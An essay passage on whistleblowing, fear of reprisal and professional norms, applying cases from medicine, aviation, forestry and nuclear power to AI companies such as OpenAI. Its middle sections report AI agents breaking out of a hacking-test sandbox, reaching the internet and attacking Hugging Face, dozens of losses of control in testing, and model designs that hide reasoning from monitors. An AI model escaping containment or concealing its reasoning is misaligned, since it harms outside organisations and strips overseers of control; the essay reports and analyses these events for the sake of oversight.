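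In January 1995 a group of clinicians met the evening before an operation on a small boy, Joshua Loveday. Bolsin objected to operating, but the others agreed to go ahead, and Joshua died the next day. Several people at Bristol, and some outside it, had known about the concerns for years.

Kennedy thought that most of the staff were dedicated and worked hard, and he did not describe a conspiracy. He also blamed poor teamwork and a national system in which nobody was clearly responsible for checking surgeons' results. Without an agreed standard, Bolsin's colleagues could dispute his figures in good faith. This weakens Bristol as evidence about fear, but it shows why $q$ can be low even for a senior doctor with data.

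### Confidential reporting in aviation

After a crash in December 1974, airlines found a way to make it less risky to report problems. A TWA airliner had descended too early towards Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it confidentially to United, which warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

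The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the collection of reports in 1976. A pilot gives her name so that an analyst can ring her with questions. NASA then removes her name from the report and sends her a dated slip. If the FAA later finds that she broke a rule, she can produce the slip and the FAA will normally waive the penalty, provided the violation was inadvertent and she reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents don't qualify.

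The scheme makes reprisal less likely and less harmful, and it had received about two million reports by the mid-2020s. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports is a poor measure of how often things go wrong.

Hiding who reported a problem would be harder at an AI company than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly into Dulles, but if only three testers saw Ardley's fault, the head of product would have a one-in-three chance of guessing who reported it, even with the name removed. An outside body that pooled reports from every AI company would hide people's identities better. Nobody passed warnings between United and TWA, and such a body could do this for rival AI companies, though they would worry about their secrets.

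OpenAI employees had no way to give information confidentially to the lawyers who reviewed Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, which cites *The Washington Post*.

### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn

For years OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Vox* revealed the terms in May 2024, after the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his stake at nearly $2 million. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreements.

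These documents are unusually strong evidence because nobody has to infer a motive from them. In most cases of reprisal the employee has to guess at $r$, but here the company had written the penalty down. The agreements also removed one use of exit, since employees who resigned in protest could not say what they were protesting about.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind by Platformer's count, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that barred staff from criticising them over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of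 the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

Platformer fairly complained that the signatories offered few details, but people bound by confidentiality agreements would have been vague whether or not they had something serious to disclose. Such agreements also hurt the company, because it can't easily show that its critics aren't holding back anything serious.

### Aschenbrenner's memo and years of security warnings

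Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote an internal memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, he shared the memo with some directors later that year, after an outsider had hacked into OpenAI and taken details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only message channels open to the whole company.

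OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He denied leaking and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He believes the allegation was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board in a memo. OpenAI told *The New York Times* in 2024 that his concerns had not led to his dismissal. The memo and the dismissal are established, but the main evidence that one led to the other is his own account.

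Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had also been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and directors since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They said that anyone with access to the company's main store of code could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. After these conversations, some staff thought management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

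Three of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its "sandboxes", the sealed computer environments where it tests new models, although employees often modified them. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps its most sensitive work separate and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One source said that in August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. If that is right, someone at OpenAI apparently came to agree with the critics, but only after models had escaped from a sandbox.

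### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI admits that in July 2026 hundreds of its AI agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's own report of 26 August, described in Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, the agents had started trying to leave their sandboxes in May. By 26 May they had reached the open internet through a software flaw, and an internal team had noticed. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response.

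Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI let the test continue. Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. The people who noticed the escape therefore either told nobody with the power to stop the test, or told somebody who did not think it serious enough. Which of these happened determines whether OpenAI needs a better reporting channel or a better manager.

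Months before the attack, two employees emailed OpenAI executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw the messages, so this exchange is fairly well established, but the claim that OpenAI then added no further protections comes from the employees. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took all such concerns seriously but needed to move faster on security.

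The two employees did speak, so their fear of reprisal cannot have been very high. They learned that $q$ was low. Anyone they told about the answer would have learned the same, and might not have bothered to write the next email.

California has since sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The state blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, and accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. It also says that OpenAI has obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's report supports part of the first, because it shows that a team saw the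 escape in May.

The state also says that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the number is alarming, but a poor basis for comparing OpenAI with its rivals. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed escapes, and *The New York Times* described OpenAI's number of incidents as the largest known. As with Edmondson's nurses, a company that looks harder for incidents, or is under more pressure to disclose them, will report more.

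OpenAI now hopes to rely less on people noticing problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that, on 29 October, the company said its new monitoring software had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the events of July. Employees may risk their careers by reporting a problem, and automated monitoring avoids that obstacle. But engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what it should find, and somebody still has to stop the test when the alarm goes off.

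### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

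All three had useful contacts outside OpenAI. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni had helped found the testing organisation Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. They connected OpenAI's safety staff with outside experts, which made them good at joint work but also obvious suspects when something leaked.

They had been campaigning to preserve the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. People can read it for signs of misbehaviour, but some new designs would let models do more of their reasoning where people can't read it. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Balesni and others wrote a proposal in August for companies to avoid such designs. He says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive. After OpenAI authorised him to speak about it to Ryan Greenblatt,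 then chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, he also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

On 1 September *The Information* reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of those called in had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 pm, and dismissed them.

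By their own accounts, they heard different reasons:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |

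None of them received a written explanation. Wang says she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with her access itself, which makes it less clear what she did wrong.

On 8 October Korbak and colleagues published a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied leaking to *The Information* and argued that the article had undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. They said that OpenAI was making up its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that conduct it treated as normal in September became a reason for dismissal in October. They also mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo, which nobody had raised with them.

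The letter ends with requests that OpenAI keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts, with clear rules on how staff may work with them.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They added that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They agreed with the letter about monitoring and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready.

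*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. This is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard in the room. The spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved Signal for work, though its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

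OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it or which policies they are accused of breaking. It also has not said whether other employees did the same things and kept their jobs. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI can use messages that have disappeared to support their case. Korbak calls the disappearing-messages setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking to *The Information*.

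Some evidence supports OpenAI's version. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of slower AI development, and there is no sign that the company dismissed anyone for signing it. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he could say so. The company also had reason to worry about secrets. Less than two weeks after the dismissals, federal agents arrested one of its engineers and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

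On the other hand, OpenAI dismissed together three of the people most closely involved in letting outsiders look at its work, and gave no reason that anyone could check. The Associated Press reported that Balesni believes the company dismissed them because they put safety ahead of its near-term interests. Both sides could be sincere if managers had tightened the rules after the leak without telling the people whose work depended on the old ones.

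On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the dispute, as Constantin reported. They asked him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring. They gave him until 13 November to answer.

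### Why colleagues may fall silent whoever is right

The researchers' former colleagues can't see the evidence either. Suppose that one of them used to put the chance of reprisal for speaking up at 3%. She now thinks there is one chance in four that OpenAI dismissed the three for their advocacy. If it did, she puts her own risk at 20%, and if it didn't, the risk is still 3%. Her overall estimate is

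$$0.25 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.03 = 0.0725$$

That is about 7%. She has the same stakes as Ardley's tester, who stops speaking up at 5%, so she now keeps quiet, even though she thinks OpenAI is probably telling the truth. In this example, anyone who gives the researchers' version more than a 12% chance of being true would also keep quiet.

Even an employee who fully believes OpenAI may become more cautious, because she doesn't know which policy the researchers broke and so can't be sure she is following it. She may stop calling METR, though she can still complain to her manager.

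Fear of this kind also spreads to everyone at once, so having many witnesses is less of a safeguard than it seems. If ten people know about a fault and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. If frightening news lowers each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to 40%.

thezvi predicted that the dismissals would chill speech whatever had happened. He acknowledged that OpenAI might have legal and ethical reasons not to explain itself, but thought it would have to convince staff that safety advocacy had played no part, or prove it over time. There is also a risk in the other direction. If OpenAI overlooked real breaches because the people responsible worked on safety, executives might stop telling safety staff anything secret, and those staff would then know less about the models they were meant to check.

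The evidence that colleagues have fallen silent is thin. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns, but he is a party to the dispute. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Wang warned them that they "could be next, without being told why". Her warning may itself make them feel more at risk, even if she meant it to make people stand together.

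OpenAI could lower that risk by publishing the rules the three asked for, which would not require it to discuss anyone's case. It later said that it had run a pilot with assessors from METR and Redwood inside the company. The three's worst fear, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end such work, had therefore not come true by the end of October. The pilot does not settle what those assessors may see or whom they may talk to.

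### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for AI whistleblowers. It forbids developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report either a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

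The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester probably qualifies, but a contractor, or an engineer on another team who notices a problem, probably doesn't. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

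SB 53's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to a journalist or to an outside group such as METR.

Suppose an OpenAI tester had reported in May that agents were reaching the internet. The agents' behaviour probably didn't threaten 50 lives then, so she might have failed the first test. She would have had a better case if she could show that OpenAI was breaking its own published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs. But she would have had to work this out before she spoke, possibly without a lawyer, and she could have lost her job if she got it wrong.

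If an employee qualified for whistleblower protection and OpenAI dismissed her, she would have to show that her report had contributed to the decision. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps her because employees rarely have access to their managers' reasons. It helps less if the company can point to a breach of confidentiality, which people can easily commit while gathering evidence of a danger.

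Even less technical cases are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger laws, argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders would find it equally hard to establish that it wasn't.

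Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or a superior. Federal law also protects staff at publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, which might include misleading investors about safety. EU whistleblower protection covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. But Constantin warned that Europe's rules may not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI blamed for most of the attack on Hugging Face.

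The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would go further. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, and of a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if that failure was legal. Staff who complained about OpenAI's security might therefore have qualified for protection. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

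Even that bill would deal mainly with dismissal, demotion and other actions by employers. Colleagues can still shun a whistleblower, for example by no longer asking her for advice or inviting her to lunch, and courts will not order them to stop. Bolsin moved to Australia after the Bristol case and described how colleagues in Britain had shunned him. In a field as small as AI safety, where people find jobs through friends, a reputation for being difficult could follow someone from one company to the next.

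Suppose a good law cuts the risk of formal reprisal for Ardley's tester from 8% to 1%, so that her expected loss from it falls from 16 to 2. If she would also be certain to lose standing that she values at 9 by reporting, her total expected loss is 11. The expected benefit of reporting is still only 10, so she keeps quiet.

A law can also raise the expected benefit of speaking. SB 53 requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to send the person who used it monthly updates on their response to the report. If the updates show that somebody is investigating, the tester may raise her estimate of $q$ from 0.1 to 0.15. The expected benefit is then 15, and she speaks despite the harm to her friendships.

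## How older occupations built professional norms

In some older occupations, people who report a fault can gain their colleagues' respect. Airline pilots expect a first officer to speak up when the captain makes a mistake, and they think less of one who doesn't. If the testers at Ardley, the hypothetical hospital software company, felt the same way, a tester would lose fewer friends by reporting a fault and might lose some by keeping quiet.

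### What makes a rule a social norm

In *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argued that a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it exists and when it applies, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need to think that others might punish them for breaking it or reward them for keeping it.

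A professional norm is a social norm among the members of an occupation. The Ardley tester who wouldn't sign off a test she hadn't seen had both expectations about testers at other firms.

Written rules differ from norms because they carry formal penalties and stay in force even if everyone ignores them. Habits, such as Bicchieri's example of brushing her teeth, don't depend on what other people do. A tester who would refuse to sign even if every other tester signed is following a moral conviction, which is sturdier than a norm but rarer.

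Company culture is easier to confuse with a professional norm. *Changing Social and Legal Forces Affecting the Management of National Forests* (Apple, 1997) quotes political scientist James Q. Wilson's definition of an organisation's culture as a persistent way of thinking about its central tasks and human relations. If Ardley's testers refuse to sign only because that is how Ardley does things, a tester who moves to a laxer firm will probably learn to sign. A professional norm is more likely to survive the move, because she still cares what testers at other firms think.

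People can avoid situations where a norm applies without breaking it. Bicchieri cites an account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help they would later have to return. Similarly, a tester who dreads refusing to sign a form can take a day's holiday when it comes round, which doesn't break the norm but leaves somebody else to sign.

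A norm also changes what its followers want, though only while they trust one another. Suppose that two of Ardley's testers must each decide whether to sign. A tester who follows the norm might value the possible results like this:

| | The other tester refuses | The other tester signs |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | 4 | 0 |
| She signs | 1 | 2 |

The figures are invented, but their order is Bicchieri's ranking for a person who follows a norm of cooperation. She most wants both to refuse, and least wants to refuse alone. If $p$ is the chance that the other tester refuses, she refuses when

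$$4p > p + 2(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.4$$

A purely selfish tester would sign regardless of what she expected the other tester to do, since signing always saves her trouble. A tester who follows the norm refuses if she thinks the chance that the other will also refuse is above 40%. If a rumour lowers her estimate to 30%, she signs, even though she approves of the norm as much as before.

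### How one person can tip a group

The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out what happens when many people wait for one another like this. He defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before she will. At that point, the benefits of acting start to outweigh the drawbacks for her.

Suppose that Ardley's five reviewers will refuse to sign once 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others, respectively, have refused. The reviewer with a threshold of 0 refuses on her own. Her refusal is enough for the reviewer with a threshold of 1, their two refusals are enough for the next, and so on until all five refuse. If the second threshold were 2 instead of 1, the average threshold would rise only from 2 to 2.2, but the first reviewer would be the only one to refuse, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two refusals.

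Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave the general rule. If $r_t$ is the share of people who have acted by time $t$, and $F(x)$ is the share whose threshold is $x$ or lower, then

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$$

The process stops when $F(r) = r$. In the first group of reviewers, one refusal puts the share refusing at 20%, which leads to 40%, then 60%, and so on. In the second group, nobody else has a threshold of 20% or lower, so the share stays at 20%.

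His own example was a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. All 100 riot, but if the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one does. Newspapers would describe a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds are almost identical. A small change can also have a large effect when thresholds follow a bell curve. With an average threshold of 25, raising the standard deviation from 12.2 to 12.3 increases the number of rioters from about six to practically everyone.

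If five reviewers have doubts but four sign and only one refuses, the chief executive may conclude that the one who refused is difficult. A professional norm can prevent this. A reviewer who would otherwise wait for two colleagues to refuse may not need to if she is sure that testers at other firms would refuse. But Granovetter warned against inferring a shared norm from similar behaviour, since five reviewers may refuse for five different reasons.

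His model also shows a drawback of sealed written votes. They stop reviewers from copying one another's judgement, but they also hide refusals from reviewers who would refuse only after seeing others do so. Unless those reviewers already expect others to refuse, or secrecy makes refusing much easier, the only reviewer to refuse may be the one who would have done so regardless of the others.

### How occupations sustain a norm

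An occupation can start by selecting people inclined to follow its norms, though this is harder than testing knowledge. Entrance exams like those the American post office used can identify a competent clerk, but not easily someone who will stand up to a superior. In training, newcomers learn when a rule applies. If they train together, each sees the others learn the same thing, which gives them some reason to expect support later.

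Rotation moves people to new posts before they become too fond of those they are supposed to check. Peer inspection lets members see how colleagues elsewhere behave, so they no longer have to guess whether others follow the norm.

Some occupations can also expel a member. In June 1998 the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, struck off the Bristol heart surgeon James Wisheart and the hospital's former chief executive, John Roylance, who was also a doctor. A hospital can only dismiss a doctor, who may then find work at another, but the council could end a career. It acted more than three years after the death of Joshua Loveday, though, and by then both men had retired. Informal exclusion is quicker than expulsion, and members can use it against the wrong person. Colleagues had already shunned Stephen Bolsin, the anaesthetist who raised the alarm, without a hearing.

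### Kaufman's forest rangers

In the 1950s a ranger in the US Forest Service worked a long way from his superiors and close to the people he regulated. He fought fires, supervised logging and decided how many cattle a rancher, who might be his neighbour, could graze on public land. Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector* recounts that the Service's leaders worried that rangers might "go native" and put local wishes above the Service's. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman wanted to know why rangers had not sided with the ranchers and loggers, and he studied five rangers in different parts of the country for *The Forest Ranger* (1960).

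The Service recruited people who seemed likely to fit, mostly trained foresters, and taught them its practices. A detailed manual settled many decisions in advance. Rangers kept official diaries, inspectors visited them, and members of the public could appeal against their decisions, so a ranger who did a friend a favour could be found out in several ways.

The Service also moved its rangers often, officially to give them varied experience and protect them from local pressure. Kaufman noticed that a ranger who changed towns every few years also lost touch with his neighbours, and the Service became the most constant thing in his life. According to Apple's summary, rangers felt they had a lot of discretion but generally used it as their superiors would have wished, which Kaufman called voluntary conformity.

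The evidence is good on how the system worked but weaker on whether these methods caused the agency's success. Kaufman observed five rangers in a successful agency but did not compare them with rangers who were not rotated. Fleischman (2017), in *Questioning Kaufman*, notes that few researchers had tried to validate Kaufman's explanation in more than fifty years. He compared Kaufman's Forest Service with two agencies that had similar structures but worse results, India's forest departments and the modern Forest Service. He attributed the difference in results to politics, including corruption and how much the public agreed on what forests were for.

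Rotation can become a tool of patronage. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) reports that officers in India's elite administrative service spent an average of 16 months in a post and had a 53% chance of a transfer in any year. Elected politicians regularly abused their power to move them. An official who can lose his post at any time has a reason to please whoever controls transfers. So although rotation protects him from his neighbours' influence, it exposes him to pressure from his superiors, which matters less if they are honest.

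The Forest Service's success also had a drawback. Apple describes the agency after the Second World War as a professional monoculture, mostly white male foresters. From 1969 critics complained that it cared too much about timber and grazing and too little about wildlife and recreation. New environmental laws then pushed it to hire biologists, who often challenged its decisions, and colleagues sometimes took this for disloyalty. In *Kaufman's Paradox* (2017), David Iverson, who had spent 29 years as an economist at the Service, agreed with Fleischman that its isolation came from the model Kaufman had described.

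In *Let's Look Again*, his reply to Fleischman, Kaufman (2017) pointed out that his book had warned of "the hazards of managerial success", meaning that an agency with so much internal agreement might struggle to adapt. He added that he had set out to explain how the Service turned its policies into action, without judging the policies.

The rangers show that selection, training and rotation can weaken local loyalties, but partly by strengthening loyalty to the employer. Ardley could rotate its testers so that none grew too friendly with one product team. The testers would then depend more on head office, which would help patients only if head office wanted to know about the faults.

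### Crew resource management

Airlines had almost the opposite problem, because their junior crew deferred too much. In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people, although others in the cockpit had known fuel was low. Investigators cited the captain's failure to accept input from his crew and the flight engineer's lack of assertiveness as causes.

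The next year NASA held a workshop on research that traced most air crashes involving human error to poor communication, decision-making and leadership. Airlines responded by training crews to share information and question decisions. This training became known as crew resource management, and *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) describes how it changed over two decades.

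United Airlines began the first comprehensive American programme in crew resource management in 1981. It borrowed heavily from courses for business managers, and pilots had to diagnose their own management styles. Some airlines' courses used games that had nothing to do with flying, such as choosing supplies for survival on the moon. Some pilots called the training "charm school". But the better programmes also put whole crews in a simulator, where junior crew members could practise challenging a captain without risking their jobs or an aircraft.

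Later courses dealt more directly with flying, covering subjects such as briefings and how to interrupt a chain of errors. From 1990, American airlines had more freedom to design their own training if they built crew resource management into technical instruction. Several also added specific behaviours to their checklists. This gave a junior pilot a stronger position than simply urging him to be brave would have, because the captain had taken the course too and the first officer could expect him to know that a challenge was part of the job. In Bicchieri's terms, the training changed what each believed the other expected.

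It is hard to show that this training saved lives, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and averages one serious accident per million flights. It should expect two accidents in four years, or one if the training halves the risk. But it would have a 14% chance of no accidents even if the training did nothing, and a 63% chance of at least one even if the training halved the risk. Helmreich and colleagues concluded that accident rates over any limited period could never settle the question.

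Researchers evaluating crew training preferred to have observers watch crews on ordinary flights, when the pilots' jobs did not depend on the result. They found that training changed behaviour in the intended way if it included simulator practice and regular refreshers. Pilots' attitudes also improved. In 2008 Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour, though too few studies had measured safety itself. This is fairly good evidence that a deliberate effort can change how people treat a superior. It is weaker evidence that the training reduced crashes, which also became rarer for other reasons, such as better aircraft and the confidential reporting scheme.

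Helmreich and colleagues reported that a few pilots at every airline rejected the training. Their coworkers knew who they were, and remedial courses did little for them. Surveys several years later showed that acceptance of the basic ideas had slipped, even among pilots who had taken refresher courses. The researchers suspected that managers had not supported the training enough and that crews had forgotten its purpose. When asked what it was for, pilots typically said it helped them work together and did not mention errors.

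American courses also worked poorly abroad. Where people thought it disrespectful to question a superior, telling a first officer to be more assertive could achieve very little. Even within the United States, courses bought from another company had less effect than those an airline designed for its own crews. A norm shared by a whole profession can therefore still need to be taught in ways that suit each country or company.

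### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry started checking itself after the accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there had at first made the same mistake, but the crew at Three Mile Island had never heard about the incident.

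By the end of 1979 the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them, so each company had a stake in the others' standards. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason.

INPO sent teams to inspect every plant, usually for about two weeks. The teams included engineers and managers on loan from other companies, who knew what a well-run control room looked like and could recognise excuses. They also took what they learned back to their own companies. Many of INPO's early leaders had served in the US Navy's nuclear programme, so they had similar training and shared a rather strict idea of good conduct.

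INPO then graded each plant. It did not publish the grades, but its president revealed them at a private annual meeting of the companies' chief executives. The head of a badly run plant had to sit among the peers whose respect he most wanted while they learned that he was putting their businesses at risk. The industry's mutual insurer also required INPO membership, so a company could not easily leave to escape embarrassment.

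Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, shows the strength and limits of this pressure. INPO had criticised it for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. Early the next year INPO told the owner's board that the company's top management was at fault, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Fellow executives had helped remove two of their own, which few professions manage. But this happened only after the regulator had closed the plant, so the case can't show what peer pressure would have achieved alone.

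The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves part of the credit for the improvement, since it tracked these shutdowns and pressed plants to reduce them. The regulator had also become stricter, operators had gained experience, and every shutdown cost the owner money. Because INPO inspected all the plants, researchers can't compare them with uninspected ones.

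Outsiders had trouble judging INPO's work. A campaign group sued for access to reports that INPO had given the regulator, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the regulator to withhold them. INPO's defenders argue that managers would admit much less if the reports were public. They are probably right, but secrecy also leaves the public dependent on what the industry chooses to tell them.

Peer inspectors can miss serious problems too. Davis-Besse, the plant whose earlier experience might have warned operators at Three Mile Island, came close to an accident of its own after more than twenty years of INPO inspections. In 2002 workers there discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold back the coolant.

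### Showing developers a code of ethics

All three programmes required years of work. Writing a code of conduct and handing it out would take much less work. In a study published in 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a written code affects ethical decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short cases involving an ethical decision and asked what they would do. The researchers showed some participants the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, and told them to consider it. These participants' answers did not differ significantly from those of the participants who had not seen the code.

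Bicchieri's account explains why. A developer who reads the code learns that a rule exists, but not whether developers at other companies follow it or would think less of her for breaking it. First officers had read plenty of manuals before 1979, but simulator practice with a captain who had taken the same course could show them what captains did and expected, which a manual could not.

The experiment doesn't prove that codes are useless, because the participants saw the code once and made imaginary choices with no consequences for them. Some may already have agreed with the code, which would leave little to change. A code might also help later, when a developer needs to show her boss that she didn't invent her objection. But a company that only publishes principles has little reason to expect its staff to behave differently.

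### Police codes of silence

A strong occupational norm can also protect wrongdoing. In many police forces, officers expect one another not to report a colleague's misconduct. David Weisburd, Rosann Greenspan and colleagues surveyed 925 American officers about this in a study published in 2000. More than 80% disagreed that a code of silence was essential to the trust good policing needs. Yet about two-thirds said an officer who reported misconduct was likely to get the cold shoulder from colleagues, and 61% said officers did not always report even serious crimes involving abuse of authority.

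Most of the officers therefore said they disliked the code but still expected it to hold. This resembles what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately reject a norm, see everyone else comply, and wrongly conclude that the others believe in it. Some officers may also have answered honestly about their colleagues but given the respectable answer about themselves, in which case more officers support the code than the survey suggests.

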